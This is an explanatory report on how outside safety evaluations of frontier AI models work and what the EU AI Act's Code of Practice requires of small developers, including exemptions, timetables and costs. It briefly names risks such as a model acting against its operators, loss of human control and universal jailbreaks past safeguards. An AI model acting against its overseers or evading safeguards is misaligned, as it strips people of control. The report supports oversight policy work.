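# Independent safety evaluation for smaller AI developers and the young market of evaluators

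## What an independent evaluation is, and who counts as a small developer

An independent safety evaluation of an AI model is a structured test in which people outside the company that built the model find out what it can do, what it tends to do, and what users can make it do despite its safeguards. The tests mostly concern general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, and severe harms: help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, or a model acting against the wishes of the people running it. Developers first invited outsiders to run these tests voluntarily, but lawmakers have since taken an interest. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and under a Code of Practice published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models are expected to bring in outside evaluators in many cases. Some American states have passed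 or debated laws with similar aims.

Most of the debate has been about a handful of very large companies, but the same duties can apply to a firm with a few dozen employees.

### The course of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with an agreement on which risk to test, because nobody can test whether a model is "dangerous" in general. A tester can find out, for example, whether it helps a person with some training in biology past a step that would otherwise stop them from making a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives the example of a "bottleneck assessment", in which experts name the abilities that a weapon-maker would need and testers measure whether the model supplies them. The developer and the evaluator also agree on how long the work lasts, who pays, and what the evaluator may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,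 2026) points out that each contract is a one-off, usually settled in private, and that the public rarely sees its terms.

The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model. This may be only the interface that every customer uses. To measure the model's underlying ability, an evaluator needs a version without filters or trained refusals, because a refusal hides an ability without removing it. Some questions require access to the model's intermediate reasoning or internal workings. To repeat the developer's own tests, an evaluator needs a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this is often hard to arrange.

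The evaluator next tries to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. A model can fail a task for trivial reasons, such as an unclear instruction, no means of running code, or a limit on the length of the answer. The evaluator rewrites the instructions, gives the model tools such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it try again. If a model succeeds in 5 percent of independent attempts at a task, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or 64 percent for 20 attempts. The 64 percent is what matters to an attacker who can recognise a success. An evaluator who allows only one attempt per task will report a low score for a model that a patient attacker could use.

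The tests range from lists of expert questions, which a computer can mark in an hour, to long assignments in which the model tries to break into a simulated network, to trials in which volunteers attempt a task with and without the model's help. The volunteer trials are the slowest and most expensive, and they come closest to the real concern.

Analysis turns the scores into a judgement, which is harder when samples are small. Suppose a model solves 10 of 50 tasks, or 20 percent. If the tasks are a fair sample of the skill in question, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points, and the usual 95 percent interval runs from roughly 9 to 31 percent. If the parties had agreed on 25 percent as the danger line, the evaluator could not tell from this test whether the model was above or below it. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks. The evaluator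 must also ask whether the tasks measure the right thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, which are common in cybersecurity training and may test real attacking skill or only skill at solving puzzles.

Last, the evaluator writes a report. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the company a formal chance to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions. They also recommend that the public receive a summary or a redacted version, while directors, and in some cases regulators, read the full report.

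Not every engagement includes all of these steps. The Frontier Model Forum separates three purposes. An outsider may confirm the developer's own tests, by repeating some of them or checking the reasoning from results to conclusions; apply different methods to see whether the developer's conclusions hold; or supply expertise and labour that the developer lacks. Small developers are the most likely to need this third kind of help, but an evaluator that designs and runs a firm's only serious tests has no other serious tests to check, and no one else reviews its work.

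### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model evaluation tests one piece of software under stated conditions, while an audit checks whether a company's practices meet a standard or the company's own promises. If a model showed no worrying skill at cyber attack but its developer kept the weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) on a server from which any employee could copy them, only an audit would catch the problem.

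Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole organisation: its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, including decisions about models it uses only in-house. They warn of "abstraction errors", conclusions about overall risk drawn from testing a single component in isolation. They grade audits by how much confidence an outsider can place in them, using four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches level 1, which they recommend as a baseline for all developers no more than about a year behind the state of the art. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is level 2. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

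The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessment a more limited role. It holds that outside assessment complements internal testing but does not replace it, and that developers engage assessors at the times and depths they expect to be useful. Brundage and colleagues see a weakness in this arrangement, because a developer that controls the timing, scope and publication of a test can shape what outsiders learn from it. Both sides have a stake, since the Forum's members are the companies being tested and several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that would do the auditing. They disagree about whether the evaluator serves the developer or the people who must rely on the developer's word. For a small firm, the answer determines whether an outside test is an optional purchase or a required expense.

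### The evaluators

Specialist non-profits and firms, such as METR in California and Apollo Research in London, concentrate on testing advanced models and developing the methods to do so. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are publicly funded and can draw on official knowledge of weapons and cyber attacks that private testers lack. Academic groups devise many of the tests that others use, though they seldom see a model before its release. The large accountancy and consulting firms, which have long experience of checking companies against standards, come to AI from auditing, as do product-testing companies such as UL Solutions.

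### SMEs and small mid-caps in EU law

The EU's AI Act has defined two classes of smaller firm since July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) inserted references to two Commission recommendations. *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003) covers micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, together called SMEs. *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) adds the small mid-cap (SMC), a firm that has outgrown the SME class but stays under a higher set of limits.

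| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microenterprise | under 10 | up to €2 million | up to €2 million |
| Small enterprise | under 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized enterprise | under 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | under 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |

A firm must stay under the staff limit but needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, on turnover and on balance sheet. The Commission explained this in its reasons for the SMC class, saying that a firm is excluded on financial grounds only if it exceeds both ceilings. Europalov's *Kommisjonsrekommandasjon (EU) 2025/1099 av 21. mai 2025 om definisjonen av små midcap-bedrifter* (2025), a Norwegian page, reproduces those reasons. An AI developer with 100 employees, €10 million in sales and €1 billion of investors' money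 in the bank is therefore an SME, unless its owners disqualify it.

A developer can lose its status as a small company because of who owns it. If another company holds 25 percent or more of the capital or votes, a proportional share of that company's staff and finances counts towards the limits. If the other company holds a majority of the votes, all of them count. A developer with 60 employees that sells a 30 percent stake to a corporation of 10,000 must add 3,000 to its headcount. A venture capital fund, however, can hold more than 25 percent without its own figures counting, so long as it does not control the developer. The rules thus favour a start-up that raised its money from financial investors over one that raised the same sum from a technology company.

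A firm loses SME status only after exceeding the ceilings in two consecutive accounting periods, which is a long time in a field where a developer can multiply its staff within a year. The SMC class is meant to soften the jump in obligations that follows, which the European Commission calls a "cliff-edge" on its *SME definition* page. Under the 2026 amendments, SMCs share several concessions that the AI Act had reserved for SMEs, such as simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems.

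The limits may not stay uniform across EU law. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) reports that the Parliament voted in November 2026 on a package of simplification measures for smaller firms. According to Italpress' *Il Parlamento europeo dà il via libera a "Small mid cap"*, an Italian news report, the package sets the small mid-cap limit at 1,000 employees and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets. Italpress lists laws on data protection, securities, batteries and other fields, but not the AI Act. The Council of member states had yet to adopt the text. The 750-employee limit of 2025 therefore still applies to AI developers.

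### The compute threshold

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose AI apply to "models with systemic risk", its class for the most capable models, regardless of the developer's size. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. The provider (the Act's term for a developer that places a model on the market) may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding this threshold. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users.

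10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum every second, they would need about 40 million years to do that many. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs around 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a training run, assuming it runs at 40 percent of its peak speed. One chip would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 chips would need about a month. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the final run would cost roughly $14 million, not counting failed experiments, data or salaries.

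Few small firms spend on that scale. By the middle of 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, had counted just over 30 models above the threshold, most of them from the largest developers. But a small firm can reach it with enough investment. Mistral AI of Paris is the clearest European case. According to press reports, it had a little over 20 employees when it raised €385 million in December 2023, and around 60 by the middle of 2024. In July 2024 it released Mistral Large 2, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, twice the threshold. By headcount, Mistral was then well within the SME class, though it has since grown to several hundred people.

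A firm can also become a provider by modifying another firm's model. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, this happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the firm cannot know that figure, the limit is a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Ordinary adaptation uses far less, and only a firm that retrains a large model on an industrial scale would reach that limit. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) per token (a word or fragment of a word in the training text). Adapting a model of 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9, or about 4 × 10^20 operations, roughly one eight-thousandth of the limit.

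Capable models also exist below the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer reported in the press in early 2025 to have fewer than 200 employees, published its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report says the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The same rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, yet DeepSeek reported that V3 was competitive with the leading American systems. The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, more small firms will be able to afford a run of 10^25 operations and so reach the threshold, unless the Commission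 uses its power to raise it. Whether a firm's size affects the risk of its model is a separate, disputed question, which American legislators have answered differently from the EU.

### Three difficulties

Cost is the most immediate problem for a small developer whose model does fall under such duties. The work in an evaluation depends on the risks in question and the model's capabilities, so the evaluator needs the same tasks, computing and specialists whether the developer employs 60 people or 6,000. Auditing a smaller company takes somewhat less work, because there are fewer staff to interview and fewer procedures to inspect, but testing its model does not. A bill that a large developer would hardly notice can equal a small developer's budget for a new product.

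A firm that can pay for an evaluation may still be unable to find an evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the main customers for this work, reports that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of the most capable models. Because evaluators are scarce, they have reasons to prefer large developers, whose models attract more attention and who can offer repeat business and spare engineers to set up access. A small firm with a release date to meet may wait or settle for a less qualified evaluator.

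A small developer may be unable to tell a sound evaluation from a weak one. No technical standards exist for evaluations of this kind, according to the Forum, so assessors design their tests differently and the results are hard to compare. Results can also vary because the same model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Repeating a test in full would expose many errors, but it takes time and computing that a small developer has already used on the original. A large developer can compare an outside report with its own safety team's findings. A firm of 60 people may have no such team, in which case it has to take the evaluator's conclusions largely on trust, and the regulator has to do the same with the firm's.

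## The external-evaluation clause in the EU Code of Practice

Appendix 3.5 of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories that develop a model with systemic risk to have independent external evaluators test it, in addition to running their own tests. The rule applies to signatories of every size. A provider is exempt if its model is no riskier than an acceptable reference model, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The second exemption matters most to small developers, and its wording changed more than once while the Code was being prepared.

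### The Code's place in the law

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but does not specify who must carry out the tests. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, mentions both internal and independent external testing, as appropriate. Recitals help courts interpret the law but do not create duties. The drafters of the Code therefore had to decide when external testing was appropriate, and some providers disputed whether the drafters could require it at all.

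Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although following it does not conclusively prove compliance. A provider that does not sign must still satisfy Article 55 and persuade the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, that its own methods are adequate.

### Four versions in eight months

Thirteen independent experts selected by the AI Office led the drafting of the Code. Around 1,000 participants joined the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

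Under Measure 17 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024), signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or suitable third parties. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the AI Act itself did not provide for such external tests. The drafters did not define "sufficient". They asked readers who would count as an appropriate evaluator, how the Code could allow for the immaturity of the industry, whether the AI Office could help providers, "especially SMEs", to obtain independent assessments, and when testing before release would be unnecessary or even counterproductive.

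A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) replaced the general aim with conditions. Under Commitment 16, a provider would have to look for a qualified external assessor for each systemic risk it had identified, unless it met two conditions. It needed enough evidence that its model added no risk beyond that of comparable models already on the EU market. It also needed the expertise and information to assess the risk itself, which it might lack because some tests depend on secret knowledge that only governments hold. If a good-faith search for an assessor failed, the provider could rely on its own assessment and explain why in its Model Report, the document in which a signatory describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards to the AI Office.

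The question about expertise would have affected small developers most. A large company with its own biologists and a model no more dangerous than its competitors' would not have needed an outsider to assess biological risk, but a firm of 60 people with an identical model and no biologist would have.

The drafters said they had received conflicting advice. Providers had told them that there were too few established evaluators, that external assessment could be onerous and unnecessary, and that the measure could turn into a pre-approval regime, in which no model could be released without an outsider's consent. Other participants had insisted on mandatory testing. The drafters responded to the concern about pre-approval by noting that the Model Report was due only at release and that a provider could reject an assessor's recommendations if it recorded the disagreement. They also planned for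 the AI Office to publish a list of assessors it recognised as suitable. A provider that chose from the list would not have had to justify its choice, which would have spared a small firm some of the work of judging evaluators.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) made external assessment the general rule. Outsiders would assess every systemic risk a provider identified, however well-staffed the provider was. The draft exempted models that were similarly safe to an existing model and models safely derived from one. Providers would have to use their "best efforts" to find an assessor, for instance through a call open for at least two weeks. Because providers still complained that there were too few evaluators, the drafters postponed the duty until 2 November 2025. They also confirmed that a provider could turn down an assessor who would not protect its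 trade secrets, even if no other assessor was available.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) contains the final wording of the clause. It drops the grace period, the separate exemption for derived models and the AI Office's recognition of assessors, and doubles the suggested search for evaluators to 20 business days. It also narrows the evaluators' task. The third draft called for external "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while the final clause calls only for model evaluations. An external evaluator can now report, for example, that a model completes 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks and leave the provider to decide how dangerous that is.

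### The similarly safe model

A signatory decides risk by risk whether it needs an external evaluator. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Each signatory adds any others it identifies in its own analysis. For each risk, it can avoid external evaluation by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model.

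Appendix 2 sets three conditions for the reference model. It must have reached the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The provider must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

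The provider then compares its new model with the reference model. It must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks (standard test questions that are quick to run), except for small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The provider must also know of no other difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. It must leave a safety margin for incomplete information and measurement errors.

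Large developers can usually use their own earlier models for this comparison, because the Code assumes that a company knows its own products. A new entrant has no earlier models and cannot inspect a competitor's closed model. Its best candidate is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is old enough to meet the date condition. A small developer could run the same tests on Llama and its own model and compare the results.

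However, access to the weights may not be enough. The Code assumes sufficient visibility only where the provider has everything it would need to do a full risk assessment of the reference model, and the weights are just one part of that. Meta, for example, did not publish the text it trained Llama 3.1 on. The third draft assumed visibility for any "fully open-source" model, but the final version does not include that phrase. A small developer relying on an open-weight model may therefore have to argue that it knows enough about the model's design and safeguards from the published documentation.

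Suppose a developer tests its new model against an older open-weight one. The new model scores 31 percent on biology questions relevant to weapons, compared with 34 percent for the old one, and 44 percent on hacking tasks, compared with 29 percent. If the other conditions hold, the developer can skip external evaluation for biological risk but needs an outside evaluator for cyber attacks. It would still have to compare the models separately on loss of control and manipulation.

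The exemption is most useful to a firm that builds a cheaper or more specialised model without trying to exceed the abilities of older ones. It is less useful to a firm that wants to compete with the best current models, because the new model's higher scores will usually rule out the comparison. Relying on an old model is also risky, because it no longer counts as a safe reference if researchers discover that it gives substantial help to weapon-makers. The small developer, which may have customers by then, has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

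A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider has tested it. The drafters considered it enough that the model was on the market and that there were no reasonable grounds for concern. Small developers therefore don't have to prove the safety of someone else's model, but a chain of comparisons can begin with a model whose risks nobody has measured properly.

### Finding a qualified evaluator

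A provider that cannot use the first exemption must search for an evaluator. The Code calls for "early search efforts" and gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example, so a provider could instead write directly to every known specialist. The provider must also promptly notify any suitable evaluators it identifies. If it still fails to appoint one, it may proceed without an external evaluation.

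Appendix 3.5 requires an evaluator to have significant expertise in the risk concerned, as well as technical skill and experience in testing models. The evaluator must also have suitable information security, both internally and in its dealings with others, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to access. Appendix 3.4 gives some indications of expertise for evaluation teams: a doctorate or equivalent research experience, the design of a published and respected test, or three years' work in a relevant field. None of these indications is compulsory. Because the four named risks call for different knowledge, a firm may need more than one evaluator.

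The second draft included a fourth qualification, that an assessor be sufficiently independent of the provider, with contract terms to ensure impartiality and a policy on conflicts of interest. The final list of qualifications omits this, but the requirement remains in the glossary. The glossary uses "independent external" for a person or body with "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" and free from its control in reaching conclusions. The definition also refers to contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies.

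The drafters did not explain when a fee amounts to financial dependence. The more plausible reading is that it depends on how much the evaluator relies on the provider's money. If any payment counted, providers could use only evaluators who worked for nothing or had other funding, and the clause would be almost unworkable. An evaluator that earns 60 percent of its income from a large developer would find it much harder to deliver bad news than one that earns 3 percent from a small developer and could afford to lose that client. On this reading, small developers would meet the independence test more easily than large ones because they buy less.

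The final text weakened some protections for evaluators. The second draft had called for guarantees against retaliation whenever outsiders tested a model, including before release. The final text puts the promise not to retaliate in Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after release. Appendix 3.5 contains no equivalent promise for evaluators working on an unreleased model, so they would have to negotiate one in their contracts. Their right to publish is better protected, because a signatory that attaches an evaluator's report to its Model Report must respect the evaluator's control over publication of the findings.

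### What the evaluator must receive

External evaluators are entitled to "adequate access, information, time, and other resources", which Appendix 3.4 describes. Access can include the model's intermediate reasoning and internal calculations, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Information can include the instructions the developer gives the model before each conversation, details of the training data, and past test results. The provider must also supply enough computing power for long and repeated test runs, and engineers to fix faults that would make the model look less capable than it is.

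A provider must not store or analyse the questions and answers from a test run without the evaluator's permission. Otherwise it could train the model on the questions and get a misleadingly good result the next time. To comply, a small developer that serves its model through a rented cloud platform with automatic logging may have to build a separate channel for the evaluator.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. This covers designing or adapting the tests, fixing faults, running the tests and analysing the results. The tests must meet the same standards as the provider's own, including state-of-the-art elicitation. Evaluators must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model. For cyber attacks, that might mean giving the model the software tools a professional attacker would use.

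Under Measure 3.5, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, unless it is similarly safe. This includes access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. A provider may choose the evaluators by published criteria, and its disclosure policy can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. A provider may also give access by publishing the model's weights. A small firm that does this avoids running a research programme, but it cannot take the weights back if an evaluator later finds something dangerous.

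### A small provider's timetable

A developer with 60 employees that needs an external evaluation for cyber attacks might post a public call on Monday 11 January 2027 and leave it open for 20 business days, until Friday 5 February. If a qualified evaluator starts the following Monday and takes another 20 business days, the evaluation ends on 5 March, and the whole process takes eight weeks. This assumes that the contract is ready to sign when the call closes, that the evaluator has working access from the first morning and that it has no other work. Two weeks of negotiation would bring the total to ten weeks.

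| Outcome | Search | External testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluator appointed | 20 business days | none | 4 weeks |
| One risk, or several tested at the same time | 20 business days | 20 business days | 8 weeks |
| Four risks tested one after another | 20 business days | 80 business days | 20 weeks |

The developer can reduce the delay by posting its call for evaluators while the model is still in training. Large companies plan releases many months ahead and can reserve evaluators just as early. But a start-up may not know until late in training whether its model is good enough to sell, or which risks its abilities will create.

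A developer may also have to go through the timetable more than once. If it deliberately changes a released model in a way that materially affects the model's abilities, it must update its risk assessment before offering the new version. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, so a minor update should not require another eight weeks, though a substantial upgrade might.

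A failed search for an evaluator is quicker than a successful one, as the table shows, and costs much less. A developer in a hurry therefore has a reason to hope that nobody suitable replies. It could make that more likely by describing the work vaguely, offering impractical terms, or posting the call where few evaluators will see it. The Code sets no minimum fee or standard terms that would prevent this. However, signatories have agreed to interpret all their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and the AI Office could reject a search plainly designed to fail.

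### Whether a lack of money counts

The Code does not mention price, so it is unclear whether a small developer has "failed to appoint" an evaluator if it finds a qualified one but cannot afford it.

A developer that cannot afford an evaluator can argue that the exemption covers it. In the second and third drafts, the exemption applied when a provider failed to "identify" a qualified assessor. An unaffordable price would not have been enough, because a provider that has received a quotation has already identified an assessor. In the final version, the drafters changed the verb to "appoint". A firm that has found an evaluator but cannot agree on a fee has, in the ordinary sense of the word, failed to appoint one. The recitals also support simplified compliance for SMEs and small mid-caps where this is proportionate.

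The rest of the text supports the opposite reading. Where Samwald and colleagues wanted to lighten a duty for smaller firms, they did so expressly. For example, SMEs and small mid-caps may put less detail in their Model Reports and may give one board member a task that larger companies assign to a committee. Appendix 3.5 gives such firms only the possibility of support or resources from the AI Office. Signatories must also provide evaluators with adequate resources, which would mean little if a shortage of resources cancelled the duty. The recital on smaller firms gives relief from reporting as its example and does not mention relief from testing.

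The second reading is more convincing, at least for a firm that has not tried to find the money. A firm that sought several price quotes, asked the AI Office for help and still could not pay would have a better case for the exemption. It should keep the quotes, because its Model Report must explain how it met the conditions.

Even if its claim succeeds, the provider must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider has decided not to release a model that can complete 50 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, and normally leaves a safety margin of 5 points, so its working limit is 45 percent. Without an external evaluation, it might double the margin and lower the limit to 40 percent. A model that scored 42 percent would then be unacceptable, although it would have been acceptable with an external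 evaluation. The Code leaves the size of the margin to the provider, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny.

The provider must run its own evaluations whether or not it appoints an external evaluator. A firm that has no biologist or security specialist and appoints no external evaluator must still test for biological and security risks to a state-of-the-art standard, despite lacking that expertise.

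### The dispute over a mandate

Industry submissions opposed the duty throughout the drafting. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to giving evaluators engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. It favoured more flexible methods after release, such as outside research and rewards for people who report flaws. The drafters gave way on unrestricted access in the next draft but kept the duty to provide resources.

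A second unsigned submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argues more fully against a mandate. It says that qualified assessors are few, the science of evaluation is immature, and nobody has established criteria for judging whether an external test is valid. It concludes that a mandate would use scarce safety resources for an uncertain benefit. It also argues that a mandate would exceed the AI Act, since Recital 114 allows internal or external testing. *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that trade bodies made a similar complaint about "burdensome" external risk assessments.

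The submission proposed that the Code encourage external assessment rather than require it, and only when three conditions were met: the model posed additional risk, the provider lacked expertise, and a qualified assessor was available. The second draft had similar conditions, but it required assessment if either the model posed additional risk or the provider lacked expertise. Requiring both would have exempted any developer with a strong safety team, however dangerous its model.

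The shortage of evaluators is real, but it does not by itself justify a voluntary rule, because the Code already excuses a provider that cannot find one. Small developers have more to fear from evaluators who exist but serve large clients first or charge high prices, because no exemption clearly covers a firm left waiting, though the submission does not make this argument.

The science of safety evaluation is immature, which limits internal tests as much as external ones. If nobody knows whether a test of biological knowledge predicts real danger, the test is no more reliable when the developer runs it. External evaluators have less reason to prefer a reassuring result, but they may have less time with the model and know less about it. A poor external test could also create false confidence in the developer's mistaken conclusions.

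The legal argument depends on what kind of duty the Code creates. Recital 114 would be a serious obstacle if the Commission tried to fine a provider only because it had used no external evaluator. It is a weaker objection to a voluntary commitment, since a provider that prefers internal testing can decline to sign and defend its own methods. A small firm may find that defence harder to make than a large one, because it has fewer lawyers and safety specialists.

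Interface, a European technology policy think tank, took the opposite position. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued that developers who rely only on their own tests are grading their own work. They cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as cases where profit incentives and conflicts of interest undermined internal checks, and noted that EU law requires outside assessment of products as ordinary as syringes and boilers. Small companies that build on other firms' models would also benefit from outside assessment, because they lack the bargaining power to demand safety evidence from a large supplier.

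They also argued that a mandate would create the missing market, because evaluators would enter it if they could count on demand, and growing capacity would lower costs. Small model developers would gain most, since they depend more on outside expertise. Until then, providers could be exempt if they found no qualified assessor in a four-week search. The final Code gives the example of a call open for 20 business days, which is also four weeks.

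The comparison with boilers has limits. Inspectors test thousands of similar boilers against detailed standards that engineers developed over many decades. Evaluators of advanced AI models have few agreed standards and few customers. In the third draft, the drafters still assumed that only a small number of providers would have models with systemic risk.

By a rough estimate, the market might be small. Suppose 15 providers each release two such models a year, and every model needs external evaluation for all four named risks. That makes 120 evaluations a year, or 30 for each risk. A team that spends 20 business days on each evaluation can complete about 11 a year, so three teams per risk could do all the work. Exemptions for similarly safe models would reduce the number of evaluations. The mandate could keep several specialist teams in business, but three competitors per risk may not be enough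 to bring prices down much, especially if developers all want to release models at the same time of year.

Soder and Oueslati's argument about market entry is stronger. The search exemption ends once a qualified evaluator replies to the call and the two sides agree. A new team of cyber specialists could therefore find customers by answering every public call in its field. But if "fail to appoint" covers any disagreement over price, providers can decline every offer, and new evaluators lose the assured demand on which the argument depends. If it never covers price, an evaluator without competitors can charge a small developer almost anything. A workable reading would excuse a provider from paying an unreasonable price but not an ordinary one. To apply it, the AI Office would need to know what evaluations normally cost.

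### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine is one and a half times that amount. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

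The fines apply to breaches of the Act, and the Code is only a means of showing compliance. If a signatory skips the external evaluation without a valid exemption, the Commission must still establish that the signatory's testing fell short of Article 55. But the signatory can no longer rely on the Code for that part of its defence and has to show that its internal tests were sufficient.

The AI Office's main evidence is the Model Report, which it normally receives by the day of release. A provider that used an external evaluator must explain its choice, describe the access and resources it gave, attach any available report, and say whether the findings influenced its decision to release the model. A provider that used none must show which exemption applied. The Model Report must also include at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant evaluation, so that officials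 can check whether the model performed to its full ability and whether the test was flawed.

The public sees much less, because signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but it does not have to name an evaluator or disclose a failed search for one. Signatories do not have to publish a summary for a similarly safe model.

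Published summaries are therefore a poor guide to how the clause works in practice, because providers have a commercial reason to mention a respected evaluator and a reason to stay silent if they appointed nobody. Only the AI Office can compare the full reports to find out how many providers claimed each exemption, how many of them were small, and how often price was the obstacle.

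## What an outside evaluation costs a small developer

Evaluating one model release in four risk areas would cost a developer about €360,000 in evaluators' time. This assumes three evaluators per area, each working 20 business days at €1,500 a day. Computing, the developer's own staff and any trial with human volunteers cost extra. The size of the company makes little difference to the bill.

### Early estimates

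The argument over cost predates the Code. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of an AI accountability report by the US telecommunications agency, summarises comments from companies and campaigners. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre estimated that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group considered the costs modest compared with the overall cost of development and the technology's impact. Protofect expected costs to vary with the size of the company, the complexity of its data and the importance of AI to its product.

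These commenters had AI systems of every kind in mind, including hiring software, so their figures are only a rough guide to the cost of testing a large model for dangerous abilities. They can still be compared with the cost of developing a model above the AI Act's threshold. If the final training run costs about $14 million, as estimated earlier, €360,000 is around 3 percent of it. That share will grow as chips get cheaper, because the threshold is a fixed number of operations. If the same run cost $7 million, the evaluation would be about 6 percent. A start-up also has to pay for the evaluation when it has already spent its training budget and cannot yet sell the model.

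Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, told the agency that the cost depends on technical expertise, legal and standards expertise, knowledge of the setting in which people use the system, data creation and labelling, and computing. Secure access and human trials add to the cost of testing for dangerous abilities.

### Evaluators' time

The rate of €1,500 a day is an assumption. At that rate, an evaluator who can bill 130 of roughly 220 working days a year brings in €195,000, which has to cover the employer's spending on salary, taxes, equipment and unpaid research into new tests. The true rate may well be higher, because AI companies compete for the same people. The 240 person-days would cost €600,000 at €2,500 a day and €240,000 at €1,000.

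An evaluator may also charge less than its costs. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that philanthropists have helped fill the funding gap so far, but that their support is unpredictable. A small developer that gets a low price one year therefore cannot count on getting it the next.

Some work takes far longer than 20 days. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template safety policy that any developer may copy. One of its rules covers models that could guide a non-expert towards a chemical or biological weapon. Before releasing such a model, the developer would verify that testers attacking it for thousands of hours cannot find a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets past the safeguards on any dangerous question. Even 2,000 hours is 250 eight-hour days, more than the whole budget of 240 person-days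 for four risks. METR offers the rule as an example, and the Code does not set a number of hours.

### Computing

Under the Code, the developer normally pays for computing. Most published cost figures come from ordinary benchmarks, but the work resembles a safety test in that the model acts as an agent, working through a long task by itself with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

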